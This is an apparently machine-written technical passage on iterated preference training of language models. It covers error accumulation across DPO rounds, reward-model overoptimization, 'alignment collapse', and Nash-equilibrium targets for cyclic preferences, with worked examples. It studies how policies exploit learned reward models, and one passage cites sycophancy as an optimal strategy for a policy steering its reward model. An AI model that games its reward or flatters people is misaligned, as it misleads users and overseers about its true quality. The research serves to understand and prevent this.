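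Suppose two responses start out equally likely, one has a true score 0.2 higher than the other, and each reward model misjudges each response by an independent random amount with standard deviation 0.5. The error in the learned gap then has a standard deviation of 0.5√2 ≈ 0.71. After one round, the policy favors the better response with a probability of about 0.61. After 25 rounds, the true gaps add up to 5, while the summed error has a standard deviation of only 0.71 × √25 ≈ 3.5, so the probability that the policy favors the better response rises to 0.92.

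Suppose instead that every reward model overrates the worse response by the same 0.5, perhaps because it is longer. The learned gap is −0.3 in every round, so the policy is certain to converge to the worse response. At β = 1, the odds of that response grow by a factor of 1.35 per round and reach about 1,800 to 1 after 25 rounds.

Real errors probably fall between these cases. Successive reward models usually start from the same pretrained network, and the annotators have the same habits in every round. The table gives the probability that the better response is ahead. In the middle column, each response's error has a correlation of 0.8 with its error in the previous round. The last column combines the constant error of 0.5 with the independent ones.

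| Rounds | Independent errors | Correlated errors | Independent errors plus a constant one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| 25 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.83 | <0.001 |

Correlated errors average out more slowly over rounds, but a constant error that favors the worse answer by more than the true reward gap makes that answer more likely with each round. PairRM's bias toward longer answers in He and colleagues' experiment was probably an error of this kind, shared across rounds.

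*TPMM-DPO* reports an experiment in which the researchers reversed a random share of the comparison verdicts in every round. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model went through three rounds of DPO with a moving reference. The first round used human verdicts from an existing dataset. In the later rounds, a 13-billion-parameter reward model ranked fresh responses from the latest model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4.1-nano preferred the trained model's answers to those of the model before preference training.

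| Verdicts reversed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 |

Reversing a share p of the verdicts multiplies every win rate's distance from one half by 1 − 2p. When 70 percent are reversed, the model gets steadily worse, as the formula predicts for an error that every round shares. When 50 percent are reversed, the verdicts carry no signal, and the win rate stays close to one half.

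The rows for 10 and 30 percent fit the summed formula less well. With so few reversals, the verdicts still favor the better response on average, so under the formula, exact rounds with plenty of data should keep improving the model, only more slowly. But in both rows, the third round made the model worse. *TPMM-DPO* attributes the decline to noise that accumulates through the reference. Noise seems to be involved, since the clean run kept improving, but real training can also overfit its finite set of comparisons, including the reversed ones.

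### Weighting the rounds differently

A developer can change how much each reward model counts by varying the KL penalty β_k between rounds. The exponent becomes Σ r_k/β_k, so a larger penalty in round k reduces the influence of that round's error. *Geometric Value Iteration* (2021) makes this argument for reinforcement learning, where errors tend to be largest early in training. It also stresses that errors cancel only under specific conditions, such as when each new error has mean zero given the earlier ones.

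Suppose the first reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the second's have 0.5, with the same true gap of 0.2. Two rounds with equal penalties put the better response ahead with probability 0.60, slightly below the 0.61 from using the second reward model alone. Making the first round's penalty four times as large raises the probability to 0.62. This weights each reward model in proportion to one over its error variance, which is best here, but in practice a developer would have to guess the variances.

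A partly moving reference instead discounts the reward model from j rounds ago by α^j. In the long run, the true gaps add up to 1/(1 − α) times a single gap, and the variances of independent errors add up to 1/(1 − α²) times a single variance. The ranking is then as reliable as one from an equal average over (1 + α)/(1 − α) rounds, which is 3 rounds at α = 0.5 and 19 at α = 0.9. In the example, the ranking is correct with probability 0.69 and 0.89 respectively. Both the reliability and the distance from π_0 level off, whereas they keep growing with a fully moving reference.

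Old estimates may not be worth keeping forever. *StaQ* (Davey, Shilova and colleagues, 2025) builds policies from only the last M estimates. On tasks that included MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, performance improved as M grew, up to a threshold beyond which it was close to that of keeping every estimate. In those games the estimated quantity changes with the policy, so old estimates go out of date. People's preferences between two given answers are more stable, which is a reason to keep old comparisons longer.

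*TPMM-DPO* uses the history differently, by merging the weights of all the models so far into the next reference. Suppose that the merged set includes the original model, that all models count equally, and that averaging weights amounts to averaging log-probabilities. For a fixed score, the total step after K rounds is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K times a single round's, or 3.8 after 25 rounds instead of 25. The model still collapses eventually, but very slowly. With 10 percent of verdicts reversed, equal merging gave win rates of 62.4 and 63.7 in the second and third rounds, and the late decline disappeared. Merging proportions learned from the preference data raised these to 62.9 and 68.4.

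### What happens to overoptimization when the reference moves

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes overoptimization, a common pattern in training against a fixed learned reward model. The learned score almost always keeps rising, while the true score rises at first and then often falls. A KL penalty is one of the usual defenses.

With a fixed reference, the penalty caps the total drift. The new policy must do at least as well on the round's objective as π_0 itself, which pays no penalty. Rearranging that condition gives

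KL(π_k‖π_0) ≤ (E_{π_k}[r_k] − E_{π_0}[r_k])/β ≤ R/β

where R is the gap between the highest and lowest learned scores. The cap holds in every round, however wrong the reward model is. With a moving reference, the same argument limits only the distance from π_{k−1}, and the total can grow without bound.

In the running example, the original model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, the learned scores are 0, 1 and 2, and β = 1. Suppose that the reward model scores A and B correctly but that C is the worst response, with a true score of −1. The table assumes that the same reward model is used in every round.

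| Round | Average learned score | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 1.46 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 1.81 | −0.70 |
| 5 | 1.94 | −0.88 |

With a fixed reference, the policy would have stayed at the first round's true score of 0.14. A single round at β = 0.2 would also end at −0.88, so the moving reference itself isn't the cause of the harm. But a developer who sees a reasonable penalty in every round may not notice that the effective penalty has fallen to a fifth of its setting.

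Retraining the reward model can correct the policy, but how quickly depends on whether the reference is fixed or moving. Suppose the reward model learns the true score of C after round five. With a fixed reference, the old error disappears at once, and the next policy gives C a probability of 0.003. With a moving reference, the errors from the first five rounds remain in the sum, so C still has 69 percent of the probability after one corrected round and 23 percent after two. The average true score then reaches 0.53, better than the fixed reference's 0.21, because the moving reference also lets the policy move further in the right direction. Recovery is much slower when the true gap is small. In the earlier example with a gap of 0.2 and a constant error of 0.5, it takes fifteen rounds without error to undo ten rounds with it.

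Recovery also requires informative comparisons. After round five, two independent responses from the model are both C about 88 percent of the time, and comparing C with itself gives the reward model no information. The longer the exploitation lasts, the fewer informative comparisons each new batch contains.

For this reason, it can be better to average at the level of the reward model, by pooling the comparisons from all rounds, fitting one reward model to them and training from π_0 with a fixed reference. In the two-response example, if pooling 25 rounds of comparisons reduces the random errors as much as averaging 25 reward models would, the better response is again ahead with probability 0.92. In the remaining 8 percent of cases, the pooled approach favors the worse response only slightly at β = 1, while 25 rounds with a moving reference typically favor it by about 5 to 1.

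### Four rounds of retraining in AlpacaFarm

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested these choices on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for simulating training on human feedback. A 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for the human judges. The policy was a Pythia language model with 410 million parameters, and the learned reward models had 70 million or 160 million. The learned reward models were smaller than the gold model to imitate real training, in which a reward model cannot capture everything that people care about.

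In each of four iterations, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, the gold model labeled the pairs, and the researchers trained a new reward model from the same starting checkpoint. They then ran 6,000 steps of proximal policy optimization (PPO) and evaluated the policy on 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps. They ran nearly all configurations with eight random seeds.

Wolf and colleagues found that overoptimization decreased over the iterations. In the first iteration, the gold score dropped below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the original model passed about 200 nats. In the fourth, policies that restarted from the original model kept positive gold scores at high divergence. The learned and gold scores also moved closer together. Most of the improvement came within three iterations, and some overoptimization remained under every design.

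Training on the pooled comparisons from all iterations worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Training only on the newest 1,000 comparisons worked less well, and training on a constant-size sample from all iterations was only slightly better than using the newest alone. By the fourth iteration, the pooled set was four times as large as the others, so the size of the training set seems to matter more than the mix of iterations in it. A single iteration with 4,000 comparisons from the original model would help separate the effect of more data from that of newer data.

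Combining the reward models themselves helped less. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the scores of all the reward models so far, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' weights. With 70-million-parameter models, the averaged versions did about as well as the newest reward model alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest one both did substantially better and came close to the results with pooled data. The smaller models may have gained little because they make similar mistakes, which averaging cannot remove. The older ones also had not been trained on the newer policies' responses, so their errors may have been larger.

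The starting policy made the biggest difference to stability. Restarting every iteration from the original model was the most robust. Continuing from the latest policy was the worst, because that policy overoptimized again in the second iteration and never recovered. Its entropy fell, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth iterations. Moving the starting weights only part of the way toward the latest policy gave steady improvement, but the most badly overoptimized seeds still did not recover.

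These results fit the summed formula, in which old errors persist only if the reference moves. But the penalty weight was only 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 nats lowered the score by only 0.02, and the KL penalty can hardly have restrained any of the policies. Restarting probably helped because it limited each policy to what it could reach in 6,000 steps from the original model. But it also discards the progress of earlier iterations, which is why Wolf and colleagues suspect that the compromise could catch up after more iterations, particularly with larger reward models.

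They also relate the loop to performative prediction, the study of models whose deployment changes the data they later receive. A reward model is performatively stable if retraining it on responses from the policy it was used to train gives the same reward model back. Repeated retraining is guaranteed to approach such a point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the data. Wolf and colleagues expect the last condition to fail, because a small change in reward can change the policy a great deal. This is consistent with the one-round solution, which divides any change in the score by β, so a weak penalty makes the policy very sensitive.

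### The policy's effect on the next reward model

A stable point is not necessarily a good one. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, prove this for a simplified case in which a response is a list of numbers y and the reward model is linear, with learned score w·y. A penalty on the squared length of y replaces the KL penalty, so the best response to the current reward model is y = w/β. The reward model then learns the true value of that response and adjusts w by a multiple of y. Since y points in the same direction as w, the adjustment can lengthen or shorten w but can never turn it toward better responses that lie in another direction.

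Under conditions that include a small learning rate, the process converges to a response that is not the best one even in its own direction. Without weight decay, which slowly shrinks the reward model's weights, the learned score of that response equals its true value, but the reward model is wrong about other responses the policy could give.

Gauthier and colleagues trace the problem to a missing term in the policy's gradient. Let θ be the policy's parameters, φ the reward model's, and φ*(θ) the parameters that the reward model would have after retraining on the policy's responses. If J is the usual objective, average learned score minus the KL penalty, its full derivative is

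dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)(dφ*/dθ)

Standard training uses only the first term, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second term, which Gauthier and colleagues call parameter steering, captures how a change in the policy's responses would change the next reward model. This term is the same for fixed and moving references because the KL penalty does not involve φ. Including it is equivalent to adding to each response's score the amount by which retraining on more such responses would raise the policy's average learned score.

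Computing the bonus exactly is impractical for large models, so Gauthier and colleagues approximate it by a response's effect on its own score. With a squared-error reward model, the corrected score is

r_φ(y) − c(y) (r_φ(y) − r(y))

where c(y) is a tunable weight times the squared length of the gradient of r_φ(y) with respect to φ. The correction lowers the scores of overrated responses and raises those of underrated ones. But the formula is also a mixture of the learned score and the true score, and at c = 1 it is the true score. Training on it would avoid exploiting the reward model's errors even if foresight played no role.

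The exact bonus is less reliably harmless because it includes a response's effect on the scores of other responses. An overrated response can earn a bonus if correcting its score raises the scores of responses that the policy gives more often. Gauthier and colleagues describe sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, as an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer the reward model into overrating it. Their theory shows that standard training omits a term, but it does not prove that including the term always improves behavior.

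They call the failure "alignment collapse", meaning a loss of true quality, not the concentration of probability on a few responses. In a simulation with ten-dimensional responses, they trained a small neural reward model on data from the latest policies for 4,000 iterations. Standard training first approached the best response, then drifted away from it.

Widening the reward model's two hidden layers from 32 to 256 units each nearly eliminated this failure, as did keeping all past samples while leaving the network small. Keeping only the latest 500 samples did not reliably help. These results agree with Wolf and colleagues' finding that pooled data works best. They also suggest trying a larger reward model and keeping all past samples before attempting a more elaborate correction.

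### A small test on Llama

Gauthier and colleagues also tested their correction on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In each of 500 iterations, the policy wrote eight short answers to one prompt, the reward model chose the best, and training made that answer more likely. The reward model was a pretrained network with only its final layer trainable. It learned from comparisons between the chosen answer and one from a frozen copy of the starting model. The procedure resembled optimization with a moving reference because the candidates always came from the latest policy and no KL penalty pulled that policy back.

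One version of the correction had access to the simulated true preferences when it chose among the eight answers. The other, called lookahead, estimated the reward model's error from how the model's scores had changed in its last update. Qwen3.5-9B judged the final models' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Excluding ties, the version with access to the true preferences won 63.2 percent of comparisons against standard training, and lookahead won 54.6 percent.

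The higher figure is hard to interpret. That version used true preferences for all eight candidates, whereas standard training received a label only for the chosen one. The frozen Llama model also supplied those preferences, scoring each answer by its average log-probability per token, so a "true" preference in this experiment favored answers that were likely under the starting model. The correction may have worked partly by keeping the policy close to π_0, and a comparison with the untrained model would help show how much of the gain came from that.

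The lookahead version is the fairer test, but its advantage is small. It won 242 comparisons, lost 201 and tied 374. The reported one-sided p-value is 0.029, and a two-sided test would roughly double it. Because all the runs used a single random seed, the p-value reflects variation between questions but not between training runs. Gauthier and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

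The derivation also assumes that the reward model trains nearly to convergence between policy updates and that its loss is strongly convex, so that it has a single best solution. Strong convexity failed at all 81 points that Gauthier and colleagues checked in their ten-dimensional simulation. Their approximate correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the one based on the full formula, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956. This agreement is only limited reassurance, because without strong convexity the full formula may not describe how the reward model would respond to retraining.

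## The Nash equilibrium as the target when no score exists

Repeated training on a fixed score leads to the highest-scoring responses, but no score can represent cyclic preferences. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a score that matched them would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, when no two responses tie, a score can order every pair the way the majority does if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle.

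Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to cyclic comparisons still produces scores, but their order depends on which responses the comparisons include. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, with unlimited data and a free score for each response, the fitted scores rank responses by their average win rate against the sampled opponents. Voting theorists call this average the Borda score.

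Suppose A beats B 60 percent of the time, B beats C 80 percent and C beats A 70 percent. B gets the highest score if most sampled responses are C, A does if most are B, and C does if most are A. Changing only the sampler can therefore make any of the three the "best" response. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by training a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts the chance that one beats the other. That chance does not depend on which sampler produced the pair.

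### Where cycles come from

Aggregate preferences can be cyclic even if every person is consistent. If a third of people rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. A single annotator can also have cyclic preferences. If the order is A, B, C for accuracy, B, C, A for brevity and C, A, B for tone, an annotator who prefers whichever response wins on more criteria will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

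Pooling judges who each rank the options consistently can produce a cycle, but only a limited one. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the three pooled win rates cannot add up to more than 2. The example's rates add up to 2.1, so some of its judges must be inconsistent themselves. The rates would fit a population in which 30 percent rank the options A, B, C; 40 percent rank them B, C, A; 20 percent rank them C, A, B; and 10 percent hold all three cyclic preferences. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1969 study by Tversky that observed such inconsistency in individuals.

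How often cycles occur is less clear. In a simulation by Liu, Long and colleagues, about 6 percent of the ways to divide a population among the six rankings of three responses gave a cycle. They also prove that, with a fixed number of labelers, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. Their most general version assumes that each labeler draws a ranking from a Luce model, which gives each response a weight and makes responses with larger weights more likely to rank higher.

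But under the Luce model, a random person prefers i to j with probability λ_i/(λ_i + λ_j). This is the Bradley–Terry formula with score log λ_i, so majority preferences in a large enough population would have no cycles unless weights tie. The near-certain cycles come from chance disagreement within a small panel of labelers. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the public's preferences are cyclic, though it is a good reason not to treat a few labels per prompt as a ranking.

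Cyclic matrices were rare in Chen and colleagues' simulations with human ratings. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the log-odds of each comparison into a score difference and a cyclic term. For the three responses above, with equal weights, the scores are −0.15, 0.33 and −0.18, and the cyclic term adds 0.88 to the log-odds of each win around the cycle. The cyclic term is larger than every score gap, so no ranking fits all three comparisons. Adding such a term to a reward model built on Gemma-2B improved its results on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 1.23 percent. Current evidence suggests that cycles matter, but not very much for most prompts.

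### A game between two policies

Comparing whole policies gives a target that exists even when preferences are cyclic. In this game, two players each choose a policy for the same prompt and sample a response from it. A random person picks the better response, and each player's payoff is the probability that their response wins. If P is the matrix of win probabilities, a player who chooses π against π′ receives πᵀPπ′, and the opponent receives 1 − πᵀPπ′. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by switching alone.

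Every policy wins half the time against itself, because P_ij + P_ji = 1. An opponent can always copy the player's policy, so no policy can guarantee a win rate above one half. Likewise, a player who knows the opponent's policy can win at least half the time by copying it. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the highest win rate a player can guarantee equals the lowest rate an opponent can hold the player to, so both are one half. Some policy therefore wins at least half the time against every other policy, and two copies of it form a Nash equilibrium.

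Researchers in several fields have discovered this policy. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) named it the von Neumann winner. In a dueling bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks two options, such as two rankings of search results, and sees only which one wins. Earlier work had mostly assumed that a single option beats all the others, and Dudík and colleagues dropped this assumption by allowing random choices. In voting theory the policy is called a maximal lottery, which Halpern and colleagues trace to Kreweras and Fishburn.

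In the example, the equilibrium gives A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Each response then wins exactly half of its comparisons with the equilibrium policy:

- A: 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.3 × 1/6 = 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.5
- B: 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1/3 + 0.8 × 1/6 = 0.20 + 0.167 + 0.133 = 0.5
- C: 0.7 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 1/6 = 0.35 + 0.067 + 0.083 = 0.5

Any opponent's policy is a mixture of these responses, so it also wins half the time. For three responses in a cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margins above one half are 0.3 for B over C, 0.2 for C over A and 0.1 for A over B, so the probabilities of A, B and C are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1. A is the most common response even though it beats B by the smallest of the three margins.

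### With a single best response, the equilibrium is that response

A response that beats every other response more than half the time is called a Condorcet winner. Suppose y* is one, and suppose an equilibrium policy π gives y* a probability below 1. Against an opponent who always answers y*, the win rate of π is

½ π(y*) + Σ_{y≠y*} π(y) P(y beats y*) < ½

because each P(y beats y*) is below one half. But an equilibrium policy never wins less than half the time, so π must always answer y*. Under Bradley–Terry with one highest score, that response beats all others, so the equilibrium coincides with the limit of repeated training on the score.

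The converse also holds when there are no ties. A policy that always gives the same response can guarantee a win rate of one half only if that response beats every other, so the equilibrium mixes responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. A cycle among weaker responses does not affect the equilibrium if one response beats them all.

More generally, Liu, Long and colleagues prove that the equilibrium gives probability only to responses in the Smith set, the smallest group whose members each beat everything outside it. Some members can still get no probability. In one of their examples, four responses form a cycle and every win is by two to one, but the equilibrium is an even mixture of three. The fourth is left out because it would win only 4/9 of its comparisons with that mixture.

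### Four targets that are easy to confuse

Training usually includes a KL penalty, so the game has a regularized version. Each player's payoff becomes their win rate minus τ KL(π‖π_0), plus the same penalty on the opponent. If the opponent plays π*, the best reply is the one-round solution with win rates in place of scores, so at equilibrium

π* ∝ π_0 exp(P π*/τ)

The policy appears on both sides of the equation because the win rates depend on the opponent. Munos and colleagues prove that this equilibrium exists and is unique.

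The table compares the Nash equilibrium with three other targets for the cyclic example, when π_0 gives each response probability 1/3. The reward model, trained on uniformly sampled pairs, scores the responses 0, 0.41 and 0. The last column gives each policy's win rate against the response that does best against it.

| Target | A | B | C | Lowest win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top response by fitted score | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
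| One-round RLHF solution, β = 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.966 | 0.017 | 0.41 |
| Equilibrium of the plain game | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.50 |
| Equilibrium of the regularized game, τ = 0.1 | 0.366 | 0.437 | 0.196 | 0.48 |

The outcome depends on what the developer updates between rounds. One round against the fitted scores gives the RLHF solution. Over many rounds, updating the reference policy after each round but keeping the same scores moves the policy toward "always B", which loses to A 60 percent of the time.

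If each round instead uses IPO and takes its opponents from the latest model, an equilibrium is a fixed point of the rounds. For a reference share α below 1, a fixed point satisfies π = π^α π_0^(1−α) exp(ηPπ), up to rescaling. Taking logarithms and dividing by 1 − α gives the regularized equilibrium with τ = β(1 − α). When the reference moves fully (α = 1), τ is zero, and the fixed point that gives all three responses positive probability is the plain equilibrium.

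### Win rates or log-odds as the payoff

A game could also use the log-odds of winning, log(P_ij/P_ji), as each player's payoff instead of the win rate. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds equal the difference in scores, r(i) − r(j). The opponent's score does not affect the player's choice, so the regularized equilibrium is the normalized π_0 exp(r/τ), which is the same as the RLHF solution.

Win rates cannot exceed 1, so win-rate payoffs reward a large quality gap less than log-odds payoffs do. With scores 0, 1 and 2, a uniform π_0 and τ = 1, the equilibrium is (0.09, 0.24, 0.67) for log-odds payoffs and (0.27, 0.33, 0.40) for win-rate payoffs. Without the KL penalty, both games have the same equilibrium, "always C". In the cyclic example, the equilibria differ slightly even without the penalty, because the log-odds margins have a different ratio from the win-rate margins. The log-odds equilibrium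 there is (0.53, 0.32, 0.15).

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, determine which payoffs preserve the equilibrium's main properties. Let Ψ(t) be the payoff for a win rate t. The equilibrium selects a Condorcet winner whenever one exists if and only if Ψ(t) is at least Ψ(1/2) for every t above one half and below Ψ(1/2) for every t below it. The equilibrium will therefore still select the Condorcet winner if a learned preference model has every margin wrong, provided it has every majority right.

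To keep the equilibrium within the Smith set, payoffs that are continuous at one half must also satisfy Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2). Win rates and log-odds do, but some preference models in use do not, because their two estimates for a pair, one for each order of the responses, need not add up to 1. Averaging the predictions for the same response across both orders would fix this.

### Repeated IPO is a multiplicative weights algorithm

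If the reference and the opponents both come from the latest model, the one-round IPO solution π ∝ π_ref exp(ηPμ) has π_ref = μ = π_k, and the rounds become

π_{k+1} ∝ π_k exp(η P π_k)

This is the multiplicative weights update, also called Hedge, which Freund and Schapire developed in the 1990s. Each response's probability grows according to its win rate against the current model. The only difference from repeated training on a fixed score is that the win rates change as the model does.

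Two self-play methods, SPO and SPPO, use this update. Swamy and colleagues proposed SPO in 2024 and tested it on robotics and game tasks, using standard reinforcement learning algorithms. According to Wu and colleagues, SPO reduces to this update when each prompt gets one response. Wu and colleagues designed SPPO for language models. In each round, the latest model writes several responses to each prompt, a preference model estimates each response's win rate w against the others, and training pulls log(π(y)/π_k(y)) for each response y toward η(w − 1/2).

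The exact target subtracts log Z from η times the win rate, and SPPO replaces log Z with η/2. This is accurate for small η because the current model's average win rate against itself is one half. IPO avoids log Z by training only on the difference between two responses' log probability ratios. Wu and colleagues argue that this difference can grow without the preferred response becoming more likely, and that SPPO prevents this by setting a separate target for each response.

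In the cyclic example, the same equilibrium is a fixed point of DPO trained on fresh comparisons from the latest model with a fully moving reference. When the sampler is the equilibrium policy, every response wins half its comparisons on average, so the fitted scores are all equal and the next round changes nothing. But the rounds need not converge to a fixed point, and Wu and colleagues note that iterative DPO has no proven guarantee of reaching the equilibrium.

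### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee for multiplicative weights concerns the average iterate, π̄_K, which mixes the policies π_0 to π_{K−1} equally. Its proof resembles the bound on the score shortfall under repeated training. Adding the logarithms of K updates gives

log(π_K(y)/π_0(y)) = η Σ_k (Pπ_k)_y − Σ_k log Z_k

Now average both sides over responses y from any competing policy π. The left side becomes KL(π‖π_0) − KL(π‖π_K), which is at most D = KL(π‖π_0). The first sum on the right becomes ηK times the chance that π beats π̄_K. Win rates lie between 0 and 1 and average one half under π_k, so a standard inequality due to Hoeffding gives log Z_k ≤ η/2 + η²/8. Rearranging,

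P(π beats π̄_K) ≤ 1/2 + D/(ηK) + η/8

With η = √(8D/K), the excess over one half is √(D/(2K)), so quadrupling the number of rounds halves it. Wu and colleagues state this 1/√K rate for SPPO, assuming the model can represent the result of every round exactly.

For three equally likely starting responses, D is at most log 3 ≈ 1.10, so 220 rounds ensure that no policy beats the average more than 55 percent of the time. Language models start from far less even distributions. If a competitor gives only a kind of answer that π_0 produces once in a thousand samples, keeping π_0's relative probabilities among those answers, its D is log 1,000 ≈ 6.9, and the same guarantee takes about 1,380 rounds at η = 0.2. Wu and colleagues ran SPPO for three rounds, too few for the bound to be useful. SPPO's benchmark gains are therefore evidence that its rounds improve the model, but not that the model is near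 an equilibrium.

The guarantee covers the average iterate, which is a mixture of every round's policy, but not the last model alone, which can keep circling the equilibrium. Deploying the mixture means keeping every round's model, because averaging the models' weights would not give the same policy. The developer could instead train one more model to imitate the mixture, but that adds a training run and imitation errors.

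### Whether the equilibrium is a good target

One argument for the equilibrium, also called the von Neumann winner, is that it handles duplicate answers sensibly. Adding identical copies of a response can change the Borda winner or the Copeland winner, which is the response that wins the most pairwise contests. Dudík and colleagues point out that the copies don't affect the von Neumann winner, because it already ties or beats every individual response. Language models produce many paraphrases, so a good target shouldn't reward an answer for having many versions.

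The protection covers only exact copies. Halpern and colleagues note that an approximate copy, however close, can change a maximal lottery. For example, if A and B tie, an even mixture of them is an equilibrium. If we add a paraphrase of B that beats each of them 50.1 percent of the time, the only equilibrium is to always choose the paraphrase.

The equilibrium also changes gradually as the population changes. Munos and colleagues describe three types of people, almost equally common, whose pooled preferences form a cycle. RLHF always gives one response if a certain type is slightly rarer than the others, and always gives a different response if that type is slightly more common. When that type's share falls by one percentage point, the equilibrium shifts only from an even mixture of the three responses to probabilities of about 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*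 (2025), a model trained toward a maximal lottery on cyclic preferences among three colors gave each color about a third of the time.

A third argument concerns welfare. Suppose each person privately values every response between 0 and 1, and prefers y to y′ with probability σ(κ × the difference in value), where κ measures how decisively people choose. A rule's distortion is the highest possible average value divided by the average value that the rule's policy achieves, in the worst case over populations that produce the same win rates. Halpern and colleagues report results by Gölz and colleagues for large κ. The equilibrium's distortion is at most about κ/2, and no rule that sees one comparison per person can do better. RLHF without a KL penalty always gives the Borda winner, and its distortion is at least about κ. The regularized game's equilibrium has the same guarantee as the unregularized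 one when compared only with policies no further from π_0 than it is.

The worst case is not always the relevant one. In an example from Liu, Long and colleagues, two labelers rank three responses X, Y, Z and three labelers rank them Z, X, Y. The equilibrium always answers Z, which beats each of the others three to two, while RLHF picks X, which has the highest Borda score. They count this as a failure of RLHF, but X can be the better response on average. If the three labelers who prefer Z value Z at 1, X at 0.9 and Y at 0, and the other two value X at 1, Y at 0.5 and Z at 0, then X has an average value of 0.94 and Z only 0.6. Borda scores tend to favor responses that most people find acceptable, while the equilibrium follows a bare majority.

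For the same reason, the equilibrium doesn't reliably protect minority preferences. Liu, Long and colleagues argue that it usually preserves diverse opinions, because under their model of random rankings the chance of a Condorcet winner falls toward zero as the number of responses grows. That result also depends on the small panel of labelers. If 51 percent of a large population prefers A to B and there are no other responses, the equilibrium puts all its probability on A. Even in a cycle, the equilibrium probabilities need not match the population's preferences. In the cyclic example, 30 percent of people rank A first, but the equilibrium gives A a probability of one half.

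Changing the payoff alone does not produce proportional representation, which for Bradley–Terry preferences means choosing each response with probability proportional to exp(r). In the two-response case, this policy gives A 51 percent of the time. Shi and colleagues prove that, without a KL penalty, no smooth payoff that depends only on the win rate makes this policy the unique equilibrium for every set of scores. With log-odds payoffs, a uniform π_0 and τ = 1, the regularized equilibrium is exactly this policy, so a developer who wants proportional answers has to keep a penalty.

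The equilibrium can also be a poor choice when users see several answers and pick their favorite. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) proves that a suitable policy with k outputs can reach a win rate of k/(k + 1), but that sampling the Nash policy repeatedly does not reach this rate. In the case with a 51 percent majority, ten samples from the equilibrium are ten copies of A, so the other 49 percent never see the answer they prefer. Ten samples from an even mixture would include both answers 99.8 percent of the time.

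## Why the rounds can circle an equilibrium, and what makes them settle

The guarantee for the average iterate does not cover the last iterate. When preferences are cyclic and the reference is reset to the latest policy after every round, each round of IPO moves the policy around the equilibrium and slightly farther from it, so the last iterate can spiral away even as the average approaches the equilibrium.

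### One round near the center of a symmetric cycle

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 1/2 + m, and the original model gives the three responses equal probability. The equilibrium then also gives each response probability 1/3. Chen and colleagues analyze this case for any reference share α and on-policy share λ.

Let δ_A, δ_B and δ_C be the policy's small deviations from 1/3, which add up to zero. The reference carries a fraction α of each deviation into the next round. The comparisons add a second effect, because A's win rate against the current policy is 1/2 + m(δ_B − δ_C). A gains when the policy answers B more often and loses when it answers C more often. For small deviations, the result is

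new δ_A = α δ_A + (ηλm/3)(δ_B − δ_C)

and the formulas for B and C have the same pattern. Think of the three deviations as an arrow from the equilibrium to the current policy. The α term points along the arrow. The win-rate term is perpendicular to it, since δ_A(δ_B − δ_C) + δ_B(δ_C − δ_A) + δ_C(δ_A − δ_B) = 0, and it is ηλm/√3 times as long as the arrow. By Pythagoras' theorem, each round multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by

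√(α² + m²η²λ²/3)

If the expression under the root exceeds 1, the policy moves away from the equilibrium no matter how close to it the rounds start. With a fully moving reference, α is 1, so the distance from the equilibrium grows for any positive step size and positive on-policy share.

The speed depends strongly on the step size η. With α = λ = 1 and m = 0.2, so that each response wins 70 percent of the comparisons it should win, a step size of η = 1 makes the distance from the equilibrium grow by 0.7 percent per round, and a full turn takes about 55 rounds. At η = 10, the distance grows by 53 percent per round and a full turn takes about 7 rounds.

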